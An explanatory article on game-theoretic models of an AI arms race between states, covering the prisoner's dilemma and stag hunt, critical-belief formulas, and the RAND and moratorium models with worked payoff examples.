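# Stable outcomes and coordination targets in game-theoretic models of an AI arms race between states

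## How an arms race can have more than one stable outcome

In an arms race, rival states build up a strategic capability, each largely in response to the other. Researchers and officials now use the term for the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China in mind. The worry is that a state may accept a higher risk of accidents, or of losing control over its own systems, because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work out when states would race and when they would hold back.

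In several models of an AI arms race, racing by both states is one stable outcome and restraint by both can be another. When both outcomes are stable, which one occurs depends on what the states expect of each other as well as on what they want. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present one such model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. They dispute the best-known view, held by critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), that no state will stop because each does better by continuing no matter what its rival does.

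### Players, choices and payoffs

Two states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint without seeing the other's choice. Racing means developing AI at the faster and riskier pace, and restraint means any slower or safer option, such as a pause. A state's payoff is a number for how good a result is for it, counting everything it cares about, including security, wealth and the risk of catastrophe. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

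| | B chooses restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

In the standard notation, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), R is the reward for joint restraint, T is the temptation to race against a rival that holds back, P is the punishment for joint racing, and S is the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone.

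Suppose two states, A and B, each get 4 (R) if both hold back and 2 (P) if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). Racing is then the dominant choice for each state, meaning the best one whatever the other does. It yields 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 4 each. Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a race for autonomous weapons in this form. A defence minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to agreed limits, and worst by keeping to the limits while the rival accelerates.

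A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint racing is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, since a state that switched to restraint by itself would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium because either state could gain a point by racing instead. In this literature, "stable" usually means only that an outcome is an equilibrium, so a stable outcome can be terrible and need not be the one that occurs.

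### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

T might fall, with the other payoffs unchanged, because racing has come to look more dangerous or because a lead would bring less advantage than people had thought. Racing stays dominant while T is above 4. At exactly 4, a state that expects its rival to show restraint is indifferent between racing and restraint. Once T drops to 3, the best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), while the best reply to racing is still racing (2 against 0). Neither choice is dominant any more, and the game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. Both states prefer joint restraint.

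This is a coordination game of the kind that theorists call a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau: hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. (If T stays above R and P instead falls below S, so that joint racing is the worst result of all, the game is chicken, where each state wants to race if the other will give way and to give way if it will not.)

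In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each state prefers joint restraint to a race between them, so an observer cannot tell which game they are in from hearing both governments say this. The games differ in how a state ranks racing alone against joint restraint, and verbal accounts of a risk often do not specify this ranking. Cobben and colleagues had a language model go through 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks and mark which of six standard games could fit each one. The 604 entries that involved real strategic interaction fitted three games on average. The instructions asked the model to be generous, so this figure somewhat overstates the ambiguity.

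The two games also differ when one state can see the other's choice before making its own. Suppose A moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would answer restraint by racing, and A can foresee that, so both end up racing. In the stag hunt, B would answer restraint with restraint, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3, so A can safely go first if it knows B's payoffs. The difficulty of the stag hunt comes from having to choose without seeing the other's move. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the article that applied this comparison of games to arms and insecurity between states, makes a related point. A state that can survive being cheated for a while need not race out of fear, because it can wait and see what the other does.

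### Outcomes that states could aim for

A coordination target is an equilibrium, or a rule leading to one, that states could jointly aim for because each would keep to it if the other did. Joint restraint is such a target when T is 3, but when T is 5 and the game is played only once, it would become one only if the payoffs changed or the states had an enforceable agreement, even if both sides sincerely wanted restraint.

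Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium when two states play the prisoner's dilemma once, but it can be when they play repeatedly. Suppose each state follows the rule "hold back until the other races, then race for good". A state that breaks the rule gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. It gains nothing by doing so if the chance of a further round is always at least one third. John Nash noted in the early 1950s that a rule of this kind is an equilibrium, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition alone can give an arms race more than one stable outcome. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because the rule relies on punishment in later rounds, and if one burst of racing could decide the whole contest, there may be no later rounds that matter.

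States can also miss a coordination target because nobody considers it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, which would leave Britain no better off after spending a good deal of money. It omitted the case in which neither built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

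### The critical belief

In a coordination game a state's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival's restraint is. Call this probability q. Restraint then gives the state qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing gives it qT + (1 − q)P. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the critical belief, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the better choice (at the exact value the two are equally good):

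critical belief = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival would have held back. Schelling (1960) gives an equivalent formula in a footnote on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*, and also interprets it as comparing the losses from the two kinds of mistake. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the first mistake loses 2 and the second loses 1, so the critical belief is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both held back.

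The critical belief of two thirds is high, which explains how the outcome both sides prefer can also be the riskier one to pursue. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice does better against a rival equally likely to do either thing. Against such a rival, racing is worth 2.5 on average (the mean of 3 and 2) and restraint is worth 2 (the mean of 4 and 0). Joint racing is therefore risk-dominant, although it gives each state half the payoff of joint restraint. In general, joint racing is risk-dominant when T + P exceeds R + S, which is equivalent to a critical belief above one half.

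Even odds are a convention for a player with no information about its rival. States usually know something about their rivals, so risk dominance is better read as a measure of how much trust restraint requires, though some theorists also use it to predict play. Under a more cautious rule, a state plans for the worst case. Restraint can leave it with 0, while racing guarantees at least 2, so it should race. The same holds in every stag hunt because S is always the lowest payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such caution makes more sense against an opponent who gains from one's losses. In a stag hunt, the rival may be happy to see the other side do well.

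Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely, and the formula can be used to measure the effect of those that alter payoffs. A state can gain more from joint restraint (a higher R), suffer less from being exploited (a higher S), gain less from exploiting the other (a lower T), or lose more in a joint race (a lower P). In the example, any one of these changes, by a single point, lowers the critical belief from two thirds to one half. The last item on Jervis's list is anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, which helps even if the payoffs stay the same.

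The formula for the critical belief depends on how much a state prefers one outcome to another, whereas identifying a prisoner's dilemma requires only the state's ranking of the outcomes. Nobody has measured the strength of these preferences for AI, so the values in any such model are assumptions, and the critical belief changes with them.

### What a state may not know about its rival

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state needs to know only its own payoffs to know that it should race. In a coordination game, it also has to form a view of its rival, and it can be uncertain about three separate things.

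A state may not know its rival's payoffs. If A has the stag-hunt payoffs but B's temptation payoff is 5, B will race whatever A does, and A would race too if it knew this. Suspicion alone can also lead A to race. A will hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is at least two-thirds. It will therefore race if it puts the chance that B is such a state above one third, even if it is sure that B would otherwise hold back.

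A government that prefers joint restraint can still decide to race. It may not know its rival's plans or its own future decision. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves. Schelling adds that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished, so no government has a firm plan for every contingency. Spying on such a government would help only to a degree, because it has not yet made some of the decisions the spy is trying to discover.

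A state also may not know what its rival believes about it, and Jervis describes how easily states misjudge this. A state that arms for its own protection tends to assume that the other side knows this. When the other side arms in reply, the first state concludes that it must be aggressive, since it had no reason to be afraid. Jervis's example is the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty.

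Removing the first kind of ignorance, about payoffs, leaves the other two in place. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose also that these payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each state knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If A thinks B is 90% likely to hold back, A's expected payoff is 3.6 from holding back and 2.9 from racing, so A holds back. If A thinks the chance is 50%, the expected payoffs are 2 and 2.5, so A races. A cannot tell from the payoffs which belief to hold. Either belief can prove correct, because if B has the same expectation about A and reasons the same way, it will make the same choice.

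Studying B's incentives more closely does not solve A's problem either. B will hold back only if it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to do so. A should therefore hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B has that much confidence in A's restraint, and B's confidence depends in turn on what B thinks A believes. Schelling illustrates this regress with a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer that the burglar simply left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

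Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, an earlier version of the same argument, asked whether such fears can feed on each other when both players are rational. In the paper's example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked −0.5. This makes it a stag hunt with a critical belief of one half, meaning that each side does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. Schelling then gives each side some chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% on each side, neither attacks on purpose. If it passes 50% on either side, both attack at once. There is no gradual spiral between these outcomes. A spiral does appear when fear makes a side more likely to shoot without deciding to, as when a householder is nervous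 or the owners of a warning system have set it to react to weaker evidence.

The result depends on both sides knowing the chances of a mistake. Schelling deliberately made these chances public in his model, because otherwise the analysis would need separate guesses about what each side thinks they are, what it thinks the other side thinks, and so on. Rival governments rarely have such shared figures.

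Without them, people can look for a cue. In one of Schelling's informal experiments, two people who could not communicate each wrote down a claim on $100. If the claims came to no more than $100, both got what they had asked for, and otherwise neither got anything. Every division that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, so the payoffs do not pick one out, yet 36 of 40 people wrote $50. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. In a stag hunt, joint restraint is an obvious candidate because it is the best result for both sides, but Schelling had doubts even about that. If joint restraint is only slightly better than striking first, each side may wonder whether the other recognizes that it is better, and may attack to be safe.

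## The RAND two-country model: when racing stops being the dominant choice

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game can depend on how the danger of racing compares with the advantage of finishing first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at RAND, built a simple model around this comparison in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The states in their model race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks.

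### The payoffs

Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk (racing). Exactly one of them then develops AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a payoff of B, which is what it can gain by adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is between zero and one half.

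Racing also causes harm, c, through misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Both countries suffer all of this harm if either one races. It is easiest to think of c as an expected loss, meaning the extra chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do. In the model, one of the two countries always develops AGI eventually, so restraint is only a slower and safer way of getting there.

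When both hold back, each can expect the average of A and B. A country that races alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Apart from the cost, this exceeds the average by

m = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

which is the improvement in the country's chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. With R, S, T and P as before, the payoffs to a country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
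|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | R = (A + B)/2 | S = (A + B)/2 − m − c |
| **Country races** | T = (A + B)/2 + m − c | P = (A + B)/2 − c |

If m is greater than c, then T is greater than R, racing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than m, the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the game is a coordination game with two equilibria.

Suppose first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 2 and x is 0.25. The average of A and B is 6. Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so m is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is 1, a country gets 6 from joint restraint and 7 from racing alone, so both race and get 5. If c is 3, joint restraint still gives 6 but racing alone gives only 5, so a country that expects the other to hold back should do the same. Joint racing gives 3 and holding back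 alone gives 1.

### How much trust restraint requires

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate a critical belief, but it follows from their payoffs. Racing gains a country m whatever its rival does. Against a rival that holds back it gets an edge of m, and against a rival that races it avoids a disadvantage of the same size. It brings on the cost c only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the cost falls on both countries anyway. If q is the probability of the rival's restraint, racing is therefore better when m is greater than qc, and the critical belief is

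critical belief = m/c

With m = 2 and c = 3, this is two thirds. The table shows what happens when only the danger grows.

| c | R | T | P | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | none (racing is dominant) |
| 2.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 25% |

Abraham and colleagues write that once c is above m, joint restraint is as stable as joint racing. This is correct in that both are equilibria, but when c is only just above m, a country would need to be almost certain that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Joint restraint becomes risk-dominant only when c is more than twice m. When c is between m and 2m (2 and 4 in the example), a country with no idea what its rival will do should race, although both would do better if both held back.

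Joint racing remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because one racer is enough to cause the full cost. A country that holds back against a racing rival therefore gives up m without becoming any safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might make a catastrophe more likely. In the example where c is 3, if the second racer adds 1 to the cost, the critical belief falls from two thirds to one half. If it adds more than 2, holding back is better even against a racing rival, and joint racing is no longer an equilibrium.

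The model also applies c in full when one country races and the careful one finishes first. One could argue that AGI built at the careful pace would be safe, and that c should apply only when the racer wins. On that assumption, a country that holds back alone gains some safety, and joint racing stops being an equilibrium when c is above m/x, which is 8 in the example. The result that joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger therefore depends on an assumption about how the risk arises, and is not a general fact about arms races.

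### When the race lasts for many rounds

Governments can change pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the two countries choose again in every round. If the countries played a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they would race in all of them. Neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

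A game with no known end can sustain restraint, but the race to AGI is not quite that kind of game either, because AGI's arrival ends it. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect an interim return on the AI they already have: C each if both hold back, D each if both race, and, if only one races, F for the racer and E for the other. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the single game.

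Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if

(1 − p)(m − c) < p(C − F)

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone when AGI arrives, and the right side is what it loses before then. With m at 2 and c at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when played once. If it is repeated and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is an equilibrium if C exceeds F by more than about 0.11 per round.

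Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make restraint easier, because interim returns then count for more. This helps only if going slowly earns more in the interim. It might, if hasty products cause accidents and a public backlash, but a country would more naturally expect to earn more by moving faster than its rival. In that case, a distant AGI makes restraint harder. When c is 3, restraint is an equilibrium of the single game, but with interim returns it stops being one if F exceeds C by more than about 0.11 per round.

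In the second version the countries can respond to each other. Both follow a "grim trigger" rule, holding back until either one races and then racing for good. Neither gains by breaking the rule if

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)m + p(F − D)

If the interim returns are all equal, this reduces to c > (1 − p)m. A country that breaks the rule gets its edge only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts. Once the rival reacts, the two race on equal terms, and both bear c at the end. With m at 2 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, restraint can hold whenever c is above 0.2, compared with above 2 in the single game.

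Much of this large improvement comes from two generous assumptions, that the rival notices the cheating by the next round and that a round of racing leaves the cheater with no lasting lead. A round represents the time a rival needs to notice and respond, which is why verification matters so much. If AGI could well arrive within that time, p is low and the threshold returns almost to m.

Interim returns can also undo the result. Suppose slow development returns 1 per round and fast development returns 1.2, whether or not the rival also races, with m still at 2, c at 1 and p at 0.9. A country can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives, so keeping to the rule is worth 6 + 9 = 15 and breaking it is worth 16. A commercial advantage of 0.2 per round is enough to make the country race, even though its loss from a catastrophe would be five times as large.

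### Different estimates and hidden aims

In the model, the two countries agree on the values of A, B, x and c. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending it in later work to include differing perceptions and private information.

Suppose instead that m is 2 for both countries, but one thinks c is 3 and the other thinks it is 1, and that each knows the other's estimate. The less worried country will race whatever the other does, so the more worried one will race too. The outcome depends on the lower estimate, so convincing only one government of the danger will not prevent a race.

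Estimates seem to vary widely, even within one country. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes. A US Department of War memo, quoted by Müller, says the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. That comes close to an official view that c is below m, though a military AI strategy covers much besides AGI. At the other extreme, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a country which understood the danger of superintelligence would have no incentive to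 rush ahead. The RAND payoffs support the weaker claim that such a country has no incentive to race against a rival that holds back, though it may still race against one that does not.

The value of second place depends on what the winner would do, which a state may not know in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) contains a model in which one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. In the RAND example, coming second to a tolerable winner is worth 2. If coming second meant subjugation, it might be worth −6, and m would rise from 2 to 4. (Abraham and colleagues make B positive, but m depends only on the gap between A and B.) With c at 3, the first case is a coordination game and the second is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that does not know its rival's aims may therefore not know which game it is in.

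Greater danger makes restraint more robust to the suspicion that a rival will race no matter what, as long as both states perceive the danger. A state can tolerate a probability of up to 1 − m/c that its rival will race regardless. With m = 2, that limit rises from one third when c is 3 to three quarters when c is 8.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed actors that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

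A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could overpower the armed forces of a great power could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. Gaining such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and rapid progress leaves little time to work out methods of control. Even a system under full control would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, so the United States might lose its liberal democracy even if it won the race.

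In the RAND model's terms, Katzke and Futerman argue that c grows with the size of the prize. Anyone who thinks m is enormous because superintelligence would be decisive has to accept that c is enormous for the same reason. This is a strong reply to someone who cites the military stakes and ignores the danger, but it does not by itself show whether m or c is larger.

They also claim that the critical belief falls as joint restraint becomes more attractive relative to joint racing, so verification that is far from perfect could be good enough. With the RAND payoffs, the difference between those two outcomes is c, and m/c does fall as c rises if m stays the same. But if a more decisive technology doubles both m and c, the critical belief does not change.

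Katzke and Futerman give two numerical examples that imply very different critical beliefs. The payoffs printed in their table make cooperation dominant, which does not match the text, and the two payoffs for unequal choices appear to have been swapped. Swapping them back gives 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone, with a critical belief of one ninth. In the other example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it regards as equally bad, so it builds. A state that saw the same 10% risk of losing control would need to be 90% confident in its rival's restraint before it held back. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect trust is enough therefore depends on their view that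 the total danger of racing is much greater than 10%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts a number on the point where the game changes. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and the other loses the same amount. With probability d the builder loses control, and both sides get D, a large negative number that stands for doom. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth (1 − d)W − d|D|, so it stops being the better choice when d rises above

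W/(W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that the case for a treaty fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. By this formula, the threshold reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

The critical belief in this model is (1 − d)W/(d|D|), which is the RAND ratio m/c with m replaced by the expected gain from winning and c by the expected loss from doom. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is exactly 10%, the critical belief is 100%, so an agreement could hold only between states that trusted each other completely. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when the probability of doom reaches about 18%, and at 20% the critical belief falls to 44%.

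*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method. If winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first side to break an agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived catastrophe risk of around 10% could be enough for both sides to keep the agreement. As a rough check, if defeat and catastrophe are valued at zero, breaking the agreement is worth at most 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the existing balance when there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% lowers that to the value of the existing balance. This calculation also assumes that the state considering a breach expects its rival to comply.

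The threshold in the LessWrong post also does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. It compares building alone, which always wins in this model, with joint restraint, where nobody builds, so neither option involves losing. The fear of losing does raise the amount of trust needed. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the critical belief at a 20% probability of doom would rise from 44% to 62%. In the RAND model, this fear can change the game itself, because joint restraint still leaves each country with an even chance of losing. An agreement to stop is therefore less vulnerable to the fear of defeat than an agreement to go slowly, at least if each side believes the other will really stop.

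Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case on the other side in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" and argues that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. On this view, m rises along with c. Katzke and Futerman make the same connection but draw the opposite conclusion.

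Aschenbrenner supports this with a comparison to nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because a state could then overpower all the others with a small secret programme. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. In the RAND model, this means x is close to zero. If a country that holds back alone has no chance of finishing first, m in the example rises from 2 to 4, and with c at 3 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Ash adds that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that had held back would have nothing to retaliate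 with, so the grim trigger rule would fail.

These are good reasons to think that m is large, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if m is also larger than c, and Aschenbrenner expects a close race to be extremely dangerous, with no margin for safety. His argument about treaties also combines two motives, the incentive to break out and the fear that others will. Only the first is specific to a prisoner's dilemma, since fear of the rival can also lead to a race in a stag hunt. His solution is for democracies to gain a lead of perhaps two years and use some of it for safety, which a model of two equal countries cannot represent. Roussel and colleagues show that a lead can give the two sides different reasons to stop.

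In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care about relative power. In their model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ > 0 measures the strength of the rivalry. Work on alignment slows the growth of capability, so a state gains security by cutting this work whatever its rival does, and both states cut it to the minimum. The model leaves disaster out of a state's security because, they argue, defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment is a prospective one.

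Racing is dominant in this model, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires both sides to prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Suppose each state has a capability of 10 and racing adds 2. If ψ is 0.5, joint racing raises each state's security from 5 to 6, so both prefer it to joint restraint. Joint racing leaves both with less security only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. Otherwise, any harm from joint racing has to come from the catastrophic risk that the formula omits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include cumulative risks of this kind, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

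The model of Catalini and colleagues is most convincing as a description of how governments behave. If officials feel the threat from a rival every day and treat a loss of control as remote, c will hardly affect their decisions, even if it is large. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what would serve their interests. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that all the cities are hurrying does not show that any of them is wise to hurry, or which game they are in, because joint racing is an equilibrium of both.

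## The moratorium model: how a lead changes the stable outcomes

In the RAND model, two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues let one state start ahead, and this lead affects both who is likely to win and which outcomes are stable. In their model, restraint means pausing the development of superintelligence.

### Payoffs and thresholds

The model has five quantities.

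- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a loss of control would be for each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, is the part that luck plays in deciding who finishes first.
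- The safety level, s, is the probability that a state keeps control of the AI if it wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it. The expected payoff of state i against state j is

chance of winning × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + chance of losing × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

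Safety costs speed. What counts in the race is a state's capability minus its safety level, so a state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 on it. With exp as the exponential function, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + s of laggard − s of leader)/σ))

Each state has to decide how to answer a pause and how to answer a race. Let p be its chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s as the racing value of 0.85. Pausing is its best reply to a pause if

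C ≥ W(1 − p)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

and its best reply to a race if

C ≥ sW(1 − p)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Each of the two states has two conditions, which gives four thresholds for C. When the states are level, p is one half for both, and the four thresholds reduce to two. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these are about 1.59 and 8.86. Joint racing is the only equilibrium when C is below 1.59, joint pausing is the only equilibrium when C is above 8.86, and both are stable when C is between those values.

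The middle range is wide because the first racer causes most of the danger. If both states pause, the risk of catastrophe is zero. If one races, the risk is 12.3% and the racer wins 82% of the time. If both race, the risk is 15%. A state therefore removes 12.3 points of risk by pausing when its rival pauses, but only 2.7 points by pausing when its rival races, and in that case its chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%.

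The trust a pause requires varies greatly within this range. By the formula for the critical belief, when C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 48% when C is 3 and 13% when C is 6. Joint pausing becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium once C reaches about 2.9.

### What a lead changes

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, joint racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table gives the range of C for each world, calculated from their thresholds.

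| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | none | above 2.16 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | none | above 5.91 |
| Gap 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| Gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

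More luck or a smaller prize lowers both limits. When σ is 0.2, a state that is level with its rival raises its chance of winning to only 68% by racing while the rival pauses, so it gains less from taking the risk.

A lead narrows the Trust range from both ends. The laggard needs a stronger reason to accept a pause, because a pause preserves its disadvantage. The leader needs less reason to drop out of a race, because it will probably win anyway. Whatever the value of W, the range disappears once the gap exceeds (1 − s) + σ ln s, which is about 0.134 when σ is 0.1. That limit is slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, so in this model an arms race has two stable joint outcomes only if a burst of racing could more than cancel the lead.

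At a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If C is 2 and the laggard races, the leader's expected payoff is 0.45 from racing and 0.51 from pausing. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62% but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. If the leader pauses, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.12 from pausing too and 0.21 from racing. Compared with joint pausing, the laggard's racing raises its own payoff by 0.09 and lowers the leader's by 0.37. Reassuring the laggard would not help, because it already knows that the leader will pause and races for that reason.

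According to Roussel and colleagues, states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level. Their thresholds support this only in the sense that joint racing remains stable at the highest costs when the states are level. The range of C over which joint racing is the only stable outcome is widest at a gap of about 0.134, where it extends up to 3.1. At a C of 2.5, level states could agree to pause and keep to the agreement, but if one of them led by 0.1, the other would break it.

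In this model, a laggard that is very far behind still races if C is below about 4.2, because racing more than quadruples even a tiny chance of winning. It does little harm, however. At a gap of 0.5, a racing laggard wins 3% of the time and causes a catastrophe 0.4% of the time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy risky technologies, a weak laggard instead holds back unless it catches up.

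### A moratorium or a safe race

When both states pause in this model, their chances of winning still add up to one, so one of them builds superintelligence, and does so with no risk. For the same reason, each state's chance of winning approaches one half, not zero, as σ grows, so σ cannot represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues describe σ.

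The payoffs therefore describe a race in which both sides take every precaution and the leader keeps its lead. That could fit a temporary moratorium that both sides expect to end in safe development, but not an indefinite halt.

The difference changes when joint pausing is stable. Suppose a pausing state builds nothing, so a state racing alone is certain to win. Assume also that each state values the existing balance at 0.5, which is what level states get from joint pausing in the original model. With W = 1, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, joint racing between level states 0.425 − 0.15C, and pausing alone −0.15C. Joint pausing is then stable once C reaches 2.33, instead of 1.59. Joint racing is stable at every value of C, as it is at every level of danger in the RAND model. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that also models a pause as building nothing, reaches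 the same result for any probability of doom short of certainty.

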